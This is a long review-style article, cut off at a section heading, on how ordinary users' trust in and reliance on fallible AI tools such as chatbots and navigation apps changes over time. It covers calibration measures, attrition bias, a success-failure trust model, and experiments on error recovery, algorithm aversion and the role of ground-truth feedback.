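# How ordinary users' trust in a fallible AI tool changes over months of use

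## What would it mean for a user's trust to match a tool's reliability?

Trust calibration is the match between how far a person trusts a tool and how well the tool performs. The idea comes from research on pilots, ships' crews and factory operators who worked with automatic equipment. It now applies to everyday products such as navigation apps, search engines, chatbots and recommender systems, which pick the next film, song or article. All of these make mistakes. Someone who uses one for months will encounter some of those mistakes, notice some of the ones they encounter, and perhaps change how much they rely on the tool. Many people are in this position. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of people who talked with a chatbot over several sessions, cites surveys in which about a quarter of US adults and over half of UK adults reported using AI daily.

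To find out whether users change their reliance in the right direction, and far enough, a researcher needs a clear definition of trust, a record of users' behaviour, a measure of the tool's accuracy, and observations of the same people on more than one date. Most studies lack at least one of these.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

The standard account comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a review published in *Human Factors* in 2004. They define trust as an attitude: a person's expectation that a machine or another person will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose if the help fails. Reliance is the resulting behaviour, such as consulting the tool or accepting its answer. Trust makes people more likely to rely on a tool, but it doesn't determine whether they do. A driver who is late may follow a navigation app's route despite doubting it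 because she has no time to compare it with another, while a driver who trusts the app completely may leave it off because he knows the road.

People's stated trust in an AI tool does not always match how they use it. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, describe people who report trusting an AI system but do not use it, and people who call AI untrustworthy yet revise their moral judgements on its advice. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, analysed data from 80 online workers who each judged 300 times whether an image held more blue or more orange squares. After each answer, workers saw an automated aid's recommendation and could change their answer. The aid's accuracy rose in steps from 50 to 100 per cent for half of the workers and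 fell from 100 to 50 for the other half. Stated trust stayed level in both groups, but when the aid disagreed with them, workers in the first group became more inclined to switch to its answer, and workers in the second group less. This is modest evidence that behaviour can follow a tool's quality while stated trust stays the same, because the shift was small and only the difference between the groups, not the trend within either group, was statistically reliable.

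Lee and See define calibration as the correspondence between a person's trust in a machine and the machine's capability. They draw it as a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical axis, so the two are equal along the diagonal. The area above the diagonal represents overtrust, which leads to misuse. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The area below the diagonal represents distrust, which leads to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

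Their account includes two refinements, resolution and specificity, that matter a good deal for consumer tools. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. A user who trusts a tool that is 60 per cent reliable almost as much as one that is 95 per cent reliable has poor resolution. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments or only to the tool as a whole. A chatbot may translate a letter well and then invent a court case. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) mentions lawyers who filed a brief with six citations that a language model had made up. A user can have the right amount of trust in a chatbot on average and still trust it too much for citations and too little for translations.

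Many users probably start out trusting a tool more than its reliability warrants. Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024), in *Calibrating workers’ trust in intelligent automated systems*, argue that people with no experience of a machine commonly assume it performs perfectly, and they give early users of ChatGPT as an example. Experience then has to bring trust down, but Lee and See point out that trust also affects what experience a person gets. People seldom use a tool they distrust, so they learn little that could change their minds. They also monitor a tool less closely when they trust it highly, so they miss occasional faults and their trust can keep rising. Two people who begin with slightly different attitudes can therefore end up with very different levels of trust in the same tool. Formal models of trust updating try to capture this feedback effect.

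### Measuring reliance on both sides

Suppose a tool answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A user accepts 76 of the right answers and 15 of the wrong ones.

| | Tool right (80) | Tool wrong (20) |
|---|---|---|
| User accepts | 76 | 15 |
| User rejects | 4 | 5 |

Her under-reliance, the share of right answers she rejects, is 4 in 80, or 5 per cent. Her over-reliance, the share of wrong answers she accepts, is 15 in 20, or 75 per cent. The difference is hard to see in her overall acceptance rate of 91 per cent, which looks only slightly too high for a tool that is right 80 per cent of the time. If each question has one right answer and she corrects every error she catches, she finishes with 81 right answers out of 100, one more than if she had accepted everything unread.

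An acceptance rate doesn't show this because very different users can have the same rate. Someone who accepted all 80 right answers and 11 of the wrong ones would also score 91, with over-reliance of 55 per cent. Someone who accepted 71 right answers and all 20 wrong ones would score 91 too. Even a rate of exactly 80 per cent, the same as the tool's accuracy, wouldn't show that a user's trust was well placed. A user who accepted four answers in five at random would accept 64 right ones and 16 wrong ones, and finish with at most 68 right answers.

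A user's reliance matches a tool's reliability when they rely on it for tasks where it does better than their alternative, and not for tasks where it does worse. Matching cannot mean accepting 80 per cent of the answers from a tool that is right 80 per cent of the time. Trust is an expectation, so it can match reliability more literally, as when a user expects about 80 in 100 of that tool's answers to be right.

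Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and concluded that trust scores do not reveal whether people rely on it appropriately. They had picked these experiments for their objective measures, and even so 13 reported over-reliance and only 8 reported under-reliance. In 20 of the 22, participants gave an answer of their own before they saw the AI's, which allows a finer measure. If a person agrees with the tool, that may be only because both had the same idea. Two ratios, for which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) sets out the formulas, leave such cases out:

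$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{user starts wrong, switches to the tool's right answer}}{\text{all cases where the user starts wrong and the tool is right}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{user starts right, keeps that answer against wrong advice}}{\text{all cases where the user starts right and the tool is wrong}}$$

A user who can tell the tool's right answers from its wrong ones scores high on both, while one who always defers to the tool scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second.

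These ratios are hard to apply in daily life. People often ask a chatbot a question because they have no initial answer. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that chatbot output can also be partly right or a matter of opinion, in which case it doesn't fit cleanly into either column of the table.

Asking users whether their trust is well calibrated does not solve the problem, because an overtrusting user would presumably give the same answers as a well-calibrated one. In *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, Rehman (2026) surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea and found that those who trusted their chosen system more also tended to judge their own trust better calibrated. Rehman states that this is perceived calibration, and that establishing actual calibration requires independent evidence of how the system performs.

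### Convergence, overcorrection and stalling

Months of use can end in one of three ways. One is convergence, in which reliance moves towards the level that the tool's reliability warrants and settles near it. To show this, a researcher has to observe a gap between reliance and that level at the start, a smaller gap later, and a gap that stays small in further readings. One reading near the warranted level is not enough, because reliance may still be falling and may drop below it.

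Overcorrection means that reliance falls below the warranted level after errors and stays there. Evidence for it must include the errors, the fall in reliance, a record of accuracy good enough to show that the tool warranted more reliance, and a follow-up long enough to rule out a temporary dip. Quitting is the extreme case, but people also quit for other reasons. *The Law of Attrition* (Eysenbach, 2005) borrows the sociologist Everett Rogers's distinction between people who drop an innovation because it disappointed them and those who drop it for something better. Someone who leaves an adequate navigation app for a more accurate one has not overcorrected.

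Stalling means that a user's reliance stops changing before it matches the tool's reliability. The user may still rely on the tool too much, accepting three errors in four, or too little, staying wary of a tool that has worked well for a year. A researcher would see no change in reliance over time, but the same would be true of a user whose reliance was right from the first day. The researcher can tell these users apart only by measuring the tool's accuracy on the tasks each user brings, since a chatbot that gets 80 per cent on a standard test might get 95 per cent on one person's recipes and 50 per cent on another's tax questions. The measurement has to be repeated whenever the tool changes.

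A rise in trust is ambiguous for the same reason. In *Tailored to you*, participants in every experimental condition rated the chatbot as more competent and more useful from session to session. The ratings alone don't show whether participants began too sceptical and moved closer to the right level of trust, or began at about the right level and came to trust the chatbot too much.

### What each kind of study can show over time

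Laboratory experiments with repeated trials, such as that of Holland and colleagues, give researchers the most control, because they set the tool's accuracy, know which answers are wrong, and can compute every ratio above. But participants use the tool in a single sitting, on a task they did not choose and usually have little stake in. Most studies of AI-assisted decisions have this form, according to *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026), so they cannot establish whether any effect persists.

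In a panel study, researchers question or observe the same people several times, so they can tell whether a given person's trust rose or fell. In a repeated cross-section, they ask different people the same questions each time, which shows only how the population's average changed. That average can stay the same while half the users become more trusting and the other half less. It can also change without anyone changing their mind, because cautious late adopters have started using the tool. Surveys of either kind mostly measure attitudes, and their data on reliance come from what people remember and report.

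In a diary study, users write down what the tool did and how they reacted, soon after it happened and in their own setting. This makes diaries good for showing why someone stopped using an app for one purpose but kept it for another. However, diaries include only the errors that the user noticed, so researchers cannot use them to calculate a detection rate (the share of the tool's errors that a user notices).

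Usage logs don't depend on users' memory. In *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025) obtained 10,536 messages that 36 undergraduates had exchanged with the chatbot between December 2022 and January 2024. They used survival analysis, which estimates how the chance of quitting varies with earlier events, to see which patterns preceded a student's departure. These included repeated rewording of prompts and signs of frustration. Such logs show when students used the chatbot and when they stayed away, but not what they did with its answers. A student who copied a false statement into an essay may leave the same record as one who read it and discarded it. In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) stress that logs also don't establish causes, because exams, news and product updates affect use at the same time.

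Field experiments can establish causes. Researchers randomly assign people to different versions of a tool, or to having it or not, and follow them in ordinary life. If the group with a less accurate version relies on it less after two months, the lower accuracy is the likely reason. However, the controlled trials of chatbots that Mitchell and colleagues survey typically run for only weeks, and participants may behave differently when they know someone is logging their conversations. Companies can run longer and larger experiments on their own products, but they keep most of the data private.

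### How attrition misleads

Any study that lasts for months loses participants, and those losses can look like a change in trust. For example, a study might start with 100 users, half of whom rate their trust at 8 out of 10 and half at 4, for an average of 6. Over six months, every user's rating falls by half a point, and 30 of the sceptical users give up the tool and leave the study. The average among the remaining 70 is about 6.4, so trust appears to have risen even though it fell for everyone. Comparing each remaining user's rating with their earlier one would reveal the half-point fall, but it would not show how trust changed among the 30 who left, and theirs may have dropped much further.

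Digital health programmes often lose many of their users. Eysenbach reports that 97 of 19,607 casual visitors completed all five modules of *MoodGYM*, an online programme for depression, compared with 41 of 182 participants in a formal trial. Reminders from research staff keep people in a trial who would otherwise drop out, so a trial can overstate how long people persist on their own. *Rates of Attrition and Dropout in App-Based Interventions for Chronic Disease* pooled studies of health apps and found an average dropout rate of 43 per cent, with higher rates in everyday settings.

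Disappointed chatbot users can act in ways that would remove them from a sample. In the interviews and written answers of *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), some people who had learned that chatbots fabricate facts went back to ordinary web search, and one wondered about giving up ChatGPT. But the direction of the bias should be checked in each study. In an experiment reported in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), 35 of 766 participants left early, and they had stated slightly more trust in AI than those who stayed.

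The usual check for biased dropout compares the first-wave answers of people who stayed in a study with those of people who left. *From Search to Experience*, a study of hotel customers that kept 38.2 per cent of its panel, found no such differences and concluded that people had dropped out at random. The check cannot establish that, because two users can start with identical trust and one can leave after meeting a serious error in the second month. Statistical corrections have a similar limitation. *Attrition and generalizability in longitudinal studies*, which combined a 15-year survey with a simulation, found that selective dropout can badly distort averages but distorts estimates of how one variable relates to another much less, except when dropout depends on both starting and later values. We would expect that pattern if people leave because their trust has changed.

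A better safeguard is to keep questioning people after they stop using the tool. Eysenbach distinguishes leaving the study from leaving the application. The two often happen together, but someone who deleted the app in March can still fill in a questionnaire in June and say whether an error was the reason.

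## What does one error do to trust, and how far does trust recover?

A visible error tends to lower a user's trust by more than a correct answer raises it, which is known as negativity bias. Over months of use, an AI tool keeps making occasional errors, and each one can undo the effect of several correct answers. A simple mathematical model shows how this could keep trust below the tool's reliability indefinitely. Experiments show that trust can drop within seconds, but their results differ on how fully it recovers.

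### A running tally of successes and failures

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, represent a person's trust in a machine with two running totals. One total, $a$, grows with every success the person sees, and the other, $b$, grows with every failure. Trust is the first total's share of the sum:

$$T = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

Trust follows a Beta distribution, a probability curve over the values from 0 to 1, with mean $a/(a+b)$. A success adds a weight $w_s$ to $a$, and a failure adds a weight $w_f$ to $b$. Negativity bias means that $w_f$ is larger than $w_s$. The starting values of $a$ and $b$ represent a person's initial attitude toward the tool. Someone who starts with 8 and 2 has a trust of 0.8, and so does someone who starts with 80 and 20, but each success or failure changes the second person's trust much less.

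Suppose a user starts with a success count of 8 and a failure count $b$ of 2, so her trust is 8/10, or 0.80. Each success adds 1 to its count, and each failure adds 3. If the tool fails on first use, $b$ rises to 5 and her trust falls to 8/13, or about 0.62. She then needs 12 successes in a row to get back to 0.80. If a failure also added only 1, her trust would fall to about 0.73, and four successes would restore it.

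A large drop in trust after a failure does not prove negativity bias. A person whose trust is 0.9 out of 1 loses nine times as much from a failure as she gains from a success, even if she weights successes and failures equally, because she expected a success. To detect the bias, a researcher has to estimate the two weights from a series of trust ratings.

Guo and Yang modelled how a tool's successes and failures change each person's trust, using data from 39 people who had each spent about an hour on a simulated surveillance mission. The participants steered four drones with a joystick and checked images for threats, helped by an automatic detector that was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time. They rated their trust after each of 100 trials. For most people, the estimated weight of a failure was larger than that of a success. The model's predictions missed the actual ratings by 0.072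 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models, but it was given each person's ratings for the first ten trials and for every tenth trial after that. It fitted some people badly, including four who reported very low trust almost throughout, whatever the drones did, and others whose trust kept fluctuating.

### Where trust settles

The model gives a formula for trust in the long run. If a tool is right with probability $p$, then after $n$ uses a person has seen about $pn$ successes and $(1-p)n$ failures. With starting totals $a_0$ and $b_0$, trust is roughly

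$$T_n \approx \frac{a_0 + pn\,w_s}{a_0 + b_0 + pn\,w_s + (1-p)n\,w_f}$$

As $n$ grows, the starting totals become negligible beside the other terms. Dividing the top and bottom by $n$ leaves

$$T_\infty = \frac{p\,w_s}{p\,w_s + (1-p)\,w_f}$$

When the two weights are equal, this is $p$, so trust converges on the tool's reliability. When a failure counts three times as much as a success and the tool is right 90 per cent of the time, trust settles at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 0.75. More experience does not close the gap between 0.75 and 0.9, because at 0.75 one failure cancels out nine successes, and the tool averages nine successes for each failure.

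| Tool's reliability | Settled trust, failure counts double | Settled trust, failure counts triple |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The factors of two and three are only illustrations, since the weights differ from person to person. But in the table, the bias lowers trust in a nearly perfect tool only slightly, while it greatly lowers trust in a mediocre one.

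Lasting under-trust of this kind does not always lead to under-reliance. Consider a tool that is right 90 per cent of the time but that users expect to be right only 75 per cent of the time. Someone who would get 60 per cent of answers right alone will still use the tool and benefit from it, but someone who would get 80 per cent right alone will reject it and miss a gain of ten percentage points in accuracy.

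### Why later errors matter less

Each new experience is added to a larger total, so it moves the average less. After 100 uses, 90 of them successful, the user in the example has totals of 98 and 32 and a trust of about 0.75. One more failure lowers her trust by less than 2 percentage points, whereas a failure on first use lowered it by 18.

This is a sensible way to learn about a tool that never changes, but it makes experienced users slow to notice an improvement. If an update raises the tool's reliability from 90 to 99 per cent, her trust rises only to about 0.85 after another 100 uses. A new user with the same starting attitude who has used only the improved version would reach 0.96 after 100 uses.

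Guo and Yang acknowledge that their model assumes the machine's ability stays constant. It also assumes that every outcome is either a success or a failure and that the person learns of it immediately. That last assumption can easily fail. In their own example, an elderly man follows a household robot's reminder to see his doctor and learns only at the surgery that the doctor has moved the appointment. An error that nobody notices is never counted.

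The model's other omissions matter more over months than over an hour. It counts uses and ignores time, so a failure yesterday and a failure last spring have the same effect. It has a single level of trust for the whole tool, so it cannot represent trust that differs from task to task. It also describes someone who keeps watching the tool, although people who distrust a tool tend to stop using it.

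### Recovery in a betting game and in a car

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of how far trust recovers after an AI system gives confident wrong answers. The study used a simulated system and questions with fictional premises, so participants could not know the answers or look them up. For each of 60 questions, participants saw the system's answer and its stated confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement, and then learned the correct verdict.

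In the control group, correct answers came with higher stated confidence throughout. Another group saw ten questions like these, then five wrong answers in a row with a stated confidence of at least 70 per cent, then 45 more questions like the first ten. Bets averaged about 5 cents in this group and about 7 cents in the control group.

The bets did not recover before the game ended. From question 41 onwards, at least 25 questions after the last confident error, the second group bet 5.3 cents on average, against 6.8 in the control group. Yet they had almost caught up with the control group in judging which answers were right, with 90 per cent correct against 92. A bet paid out whenever the participant's judgement was right, including a judgement that the system was wrong, so the low bets may reflect people's doubts about themselves as well as about the system.

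A single error did much less harm. Dhuliawala and colleagues varied the number of confident errors from one to nine across separate groups. One error lowered bets by about half a cent, a difference that could easily be chance. Three errors lowered them by 0.8 cents and five by 1.4 cents, while seven or nine did no more harm than five.

Drivers in a simulator regained trust much faster. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, recruited 40 people with little or no experience of automated driving. The car steered itself along a motorway, and they could watch YouTube as it drove. On the last of three 15-minute drives, it swerved hard into the neighbouring lane twice, for about 20 seconds each time. The drivers rated their trust from 1 to 7 at eight points along the way.

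Drivers' trust ratings fell by about a third immediately after a failure. Half of the drivers experienced both swerves early in the drive, which left time to measure any recovery. Their trust was already rising ten seconds after the second swerve and recovered fully before the drive ended. Drivers' behaviour followed a similar pattern. Eye-tracking glasses showed that they watched the road more as soon as the car failed, but soon went back to their videos.

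One likely reason for the difference is that drivers received more evidence than bettors. A driver sees the car hold its lane continuously, while a bettor sees one result at a time. The confident errors also gave bettors reason to doubt the stated confidence, their only clue.

Trust that recovers fully isn't necessarily well calibrated. The car had left its lane twice in 15 minutes, and the drivers had no information about its limitations. Ebinger and colleagues treat the slow return of trust as a drawback, because wary drivers lose the benefits of automation for a while. That is right if the fault has gone, but if it might come back, a driver who is watching videos again within minutes trusts the car too much.

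An apology can speed up recovery without giving the user any new evidence about reliability. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), average trust in a robot was 74 points after it gathered information successfully and fell to 54 when it failed. The robot then apologised and displayed a sad face, and trust rose to 62, recovering 38 per cent of the loss. After two failures and two apologies, trust ended at 61, slightly below the 65 participants reported before working with the robot.

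### Early, easy and confident errors

If trust works as Guo and Yang's model describes, early errors should do the most damage, because the user's totals of successes and failures are still small. The evidence for this is weak. Ebinger and colleagues discuss two earlier studies of other kinds of automation that reached opposite conclusions, which they attribute to how each study measured trust. One study questioned people only at the end, when a late failure was still fresh, and found late failures worse. The other added up ratings collected along the way and found early failures worse, but after an early failure, more of those ratings fall in the period when trust is still recovering.

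Ebinger and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing trust immediately before and after the failure. Trust fell by 31 per cent when the failure came early in the drive and by 35 per cent when it came late, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With only 20 drivers in each group, they could have missed a moderate effect of timing. The early failure was also not a true first impression, because everyone had already completed two drives. However, the researchers told them that each drive used a different version of the system.

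Better evidence supports the idea that errors on easy tasks are especially damaging to trust. In *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman ran four experiments on mistakes that even people with limited expertise confidently recognise. Participants were less willing to rely on an algorithm after such a mistake than after one that was equally wrong but harder to spot. This held for both a statistical model that estimated quantities and a large language model that solved reasoning problems.

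People may reason that a tool that fails at something easy can't be trusted with anything hard. This reasoning usually works for human advisers, since someone who can't add is unlikely to be good at calculus. It works less well for AI tools, which can fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at ones they find hard. A user who sees a chatbot miscount the letters in a word may turn down its good help with a contract.

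The betting game suggests that an error reduces trust more when the system sounds sure. Even in the control group, the simulated system was right only 70 per cent of the time, so each person saw about 18 wrong answers. Those answers came with low or middling confidence, and bets still rose over the session. But five wrong answers with high confidence kept bets down for the rest of the game. Bets also fell, though by less, in another group that saw five correct answers with a stated confidence of 10 to 40 per cent.

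Distrust also spread from one kind of question to another. When the confident errors were all in mathematics or all in trivia, participants lowered their bets on both, by 0.9 cents for the kind of question the system had got wrong and 0.5 cents for the other. So people only partly distinguished between the system's strengths and weaknesses.

### Do people forgive humans more easily than machines?

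*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) claims that people lose confidence in algorithms faster than in humans who make the same mistake. It introduces the claim with the example of a driver who leaves her usual route to avoid traffic and arrives 20 minutes late. She will probably shrug off her own misjudgement, but if her GPS had made the same mistake, she might hesitate to follow it again.

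In the first of five studies, 361 people played the part of admissions officers and forecast how well business students had done. Half of them first saw a statistical model's forecasts for 15 students next to the true results. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own for ten more students. *An example data analysis*, which reworks the original data, reports that 116 of the 181 people who had not seen the model perform chose it (64 per cent), compared with 44 of the 180 who had (24 per cent). The model was more accurate than the participants, so most of those who had seen it perform chose the less accurate forecasts.

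The effect was smaller in a study in which 1,036 people forecast how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. According to *Reproducing the original findings*, 57 per cent of those who had not seen the model perform chose it, compared with 43 per cent of those who had. The model's average error was about half that of the participants.

The airline study also asked people how many of the 50 states the model would rank exactly right. Participants who had seen no forecasts guessed about 30. Those who had seen the model's forecasts guessed about 15, and the true figure was 6. Seeing the model's errors therefore made people's expectations more accurate, but it also made them less likely to choose the model, which was the better forecaster. Their opinion of the model fell, but their confidence in their own forecasts hardly changed when they saw their own, larger errors. Judging a tool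 more accurately may not help people decide when to rely on it if they misjudge the alternative.

A common explanation is that people expect machines to be perfect. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* describes users who take any error as a sign that the whole system is inadequate. Lucas and colleagues argue that people can regain trust in a machine that performs well, but not their initial blind faith. The airline study only partly supports this explanation. Even among people who thought the model more likely than themselves to make a perfect forecast, 55 per cent of those who had seen it perform chose it, compared with 63 per cent of those who had not.

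Later work has narrowed the claim. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that lay people followed the same advice more closely when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. The findings are compatible with the 2015 experiments because these participants had not watched the algorithm make mistakes. Most people in the 2015 experiments also preferred the model until they saw its record.

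Experiments by Müller-Trede and colleagues more directly challenge the idea that people are prejudiced against machines. Participants avoided a person who had made a blatant mistake much as they avoided an algorithm that had made the same one. When the researchers repeated an influential earlier study, blatant mistakes also seemed to contribute to the aversion to algorithms. If so, part of the apparent prejudice is an ordinary reaction to obvious incompetence.

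Estimates of how common algorithm aversion is also depend on how researchers define it. *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* notes that some use the term only when people reject an algorithm that is recognisably the best option, while others use it for any basic disapproval of algorithms. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), which pooled many experiments, concluded that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment. Otherwise they prefer humans, with a medium-sized effect of about half a standard deviation.

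Participants in the 2015 experiments also had to rely on the algorithm entirely or not at all, a choice that users of everyday tools seldom face. A driver can follow her navigation app on most trips and overrule it near home. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. In one experiment with a chat assistant, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants rated the assistant unreliable but still followed its advice on 61 per cent of the final trials.

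### From minutes to months

The betting game took under seven minutes on average, and the drive with the swerves took about 15. Such results may not extend to long-term use, because in Guo and Yang's model trust is easiest to move early on, and experiments mostly cover that period. Someone who asks a chatbot five questions a day passes 100 in three weeks, and by then a single error should have little effect on her trust. If the model is right, laboratory studies overstate how much one mistake affects an established user.

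Errors also come closer together in experiments than in everyday use. Five confident mistakes in a row look like a breakdown, but users might dismiss each one as an exception if the five were spread over two months. Dhuliawala and colleagues note that people use a search engine in bursts, when they need to know something, and that the gaps might weaken both trust and distrust.

Other differences have the opposite effect. Participants in an experiment normally have to continue to the end, so they see the successes that follow a failure. People at home can switch to another app after a failure, so a drop in trust that would have lasted ten minutes in the laboratory may become permanent.

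*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* reports that 49 per cent of participants said a chatbot's fabrications had left their trust unchanged, 20 per cent reported a small decrease and 31 per cent a significant loss. These everyday users' accounts fit neither a general collapse of trust nor a full recovery, though they are recollections, not records of behaviour. Some of those who reported a significant loss had not known that chatbots fabricate things, and probably lost their trust when they read an example during the survey. One of them, who had until then treated AI's answers as correct whether they were or not, wrote that every answer it had ever given them now felt uncertain.

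## Can users learn how reliable a tool is if no one tells them when it was wrong?

A running tally of successes and failures, like the one in Guo and Yang's model, works only if the user can tell them apart. This is easy with some tools, as when a navigation app sends a driver to a closed road and she sees the mistake. But a wrong date or tax rule from a chatbot looks like a right one, and the user learns of the error only if she already knows the answer, looks it up or suffers the consequences. All of these are forms of ground-truth feedback, which is information from outside the tool that shows whether its answer was correct. Without such feedback, people may rely on an assistant that is always wrong as much as on one that is always right.

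### Four experiments with right and wrong assistants

Jones, Wong and colleagues tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, most of them on physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question asked which is smoother, a billiard ball or a model of the Earth the same size. The questions were hard enough that students in a pilot group got 47 per cent right, about the same as guessing.

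Each participant then discussed five of the questions, one at a time, with a chatbot. They knew it only as "an advisor" that might not always be correct. The researchers had instructed the chatbot (GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments, GPT-5 in the fourth) to argue for a particular answer, true or false, as persuasively as it could. Most conversations lasted about six messages.

In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time with some participants, half the time with others, and never with the rest. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer, and the researchers counted how many people switched to its side. If participants had learned from the first four conversations, fewer should have switched in the groups where the assistant had been wrong more often.

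In the first experiment, 123 students saw the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, which they felt unsure about, the always-right assistant persuaded 95 per cent of its users, the half-right assistant 80 per cent and the always-wrong assistant 61 per cent. In the second experiment, 128 students followed the same procedure but never saw the correct answers. The assistant persuaded about nine in ten of them, whether it had been right always, half the time or never.

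Because the first two experiments took place at different times, the students in them might have differed in some other way. For the third, Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. They also made the last conversation a harder test. The assistant always argued for the wrong answer to the question that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95 per cent on average). With feedback, 67 per cent of participants gave up their correct answer if the assistant had been right until then, and 21 per cent did so if it had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

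| Experiment | Feedback | Persuaded by always-right assistant | By half-right assistant | By always-wrong assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4 | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |

The 67 per cent also measures over-reliance. The assistant had been right four times out of four, which gave these people good reason to trust it, so they abandoned a correct answer they had been almost sure of. Users can learn from feedback how often a tool is right, but not whether its next answer will be wrong.

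Some students in the third experiment saw only a one-line hint stating an answer, with no conversation. Fewer people followed the hints, but feedback had a similar effect. After a good record, 25 per cent followed the last hint, compared with 6 per cent after a bad one. This suggests that people treat a chatbot's record much as they treat any other signal's, and do not need a conversation to learn from it.

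### Human advisers and high initial trust

In the fourth experiment, 263 US adults received advice from either GPT-5 or another participant, and saw the correct answers afterwards. The researchers had told both kinds of adviser to argue for a particular answer. Over the five conversations, participants ended up agreeing with the chatbot 83 per cent of the time and with the human adviser 65 per cent. A good record helped only the chatbot, which in the last conversation persuaded 90 per cent of participants if it had always been right and 55 per cent if it had been right half the time. Human advisers with the same records persuaded 51 and 45 per cent.

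This is weak evidence that people prefer machines as such. Even when defending the right answer, the human advisers made false statements in 35 per cent of conversations, compared with about 5 per cent for the chatbot. One claimed that Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall. Participants who heard such arguments may have given the adviser little credit when the answer turned out to be right.

In Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, 83 per cent of those who disagreed with the chatbot in their first conversation switched to its answer. The researchers had expected people to start out wary and rely on the assistant more once it had proved itself. After four right answers the figure was 90 per cent, an increase that could be due to chance. Adjusting for the chatbot's early advice being more often true, which makes the comparison fairer, the rise was from 74 to 90 per cent. Overall, reliance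 started high and fell mainly when feedback revealed errors. People who rely heavily on a poor tool from the start can adjust only if they find out that it is poor.

### Noticing an error without drawing a conclusion

Participants without feedback noticed some of the errors. In the first four conversations of the second experiment, the always-right assistant persuaded 83 per cent of those who disagreed with it, while the always-wrong one persuaded 53 per cent. Afterwards, participants judged that the always-right assistant had made fewer incorrect statements. Yet in the fifth conversation they followed both equally. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

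People could resist false arguments only when they already knew a good deal, and people mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know. Across the four experiments, participants who were 50 per cent confident in an answer were about as easy to persuade of a falsehood as of the truth. At 90 per cent confidence, true arguments had an advantage of about 17 percentage points. But confidence was a poor guide, since 45 per cent of answers given with at least 90 per cent confidence were wrong. Participants who rated themselves more expert in a subject were no harder to mislead.

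Users can also learn from how often a tool agrees with them. A user who is usually right will agree with an accurate tool more often than with an inaccurate one, so she can learn something about its quality without seeing the correct answers. Jones and colleagues removed this clue by choosing questions so that the assistant agreed with each student exactly half the time, however accurate it was. Everyday users may therefore learn a little more than the students did.

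Agreement can also mislead people who get no feedback. In *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, Jaquiery and Yeung (2024) let people choose between an adviser who was more accurate and one who agreed with them more often. In a task about dates, participants without feedback chose the two advisers almost equally often. A similar group of about 30 people who got feedback chose the accurate adviser 83 per cent of the time.

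Even clear feedback does not always change people's minds. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, participants learned immediately how well they had done with an automated aid whose reliability changed during the session, but their trust did not change with it. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) describes users whose stated beliefs about an AI repeatedly did not change after corrective feedback. Early results may have already fixed their impression. They may also have grown tired of answering the same question, in which case their beliefs may have changed more than their answers did.

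Participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues had five short conversations in one sitting and were not paid for correct answers. In the first three experiments, they were students at one university. Someone who uses a chatbot for months has hundreds of conversations and may discover an error weeks later, when a colleague corrects her or a recipe fails. But real feedback is often vague. A rejected job application, for example, does not show whether the chatbot's advice was at fault. More time would help only if it brought more information, and in the second experiment reliance did not change from one conversation to the next.

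### When silence counts as success

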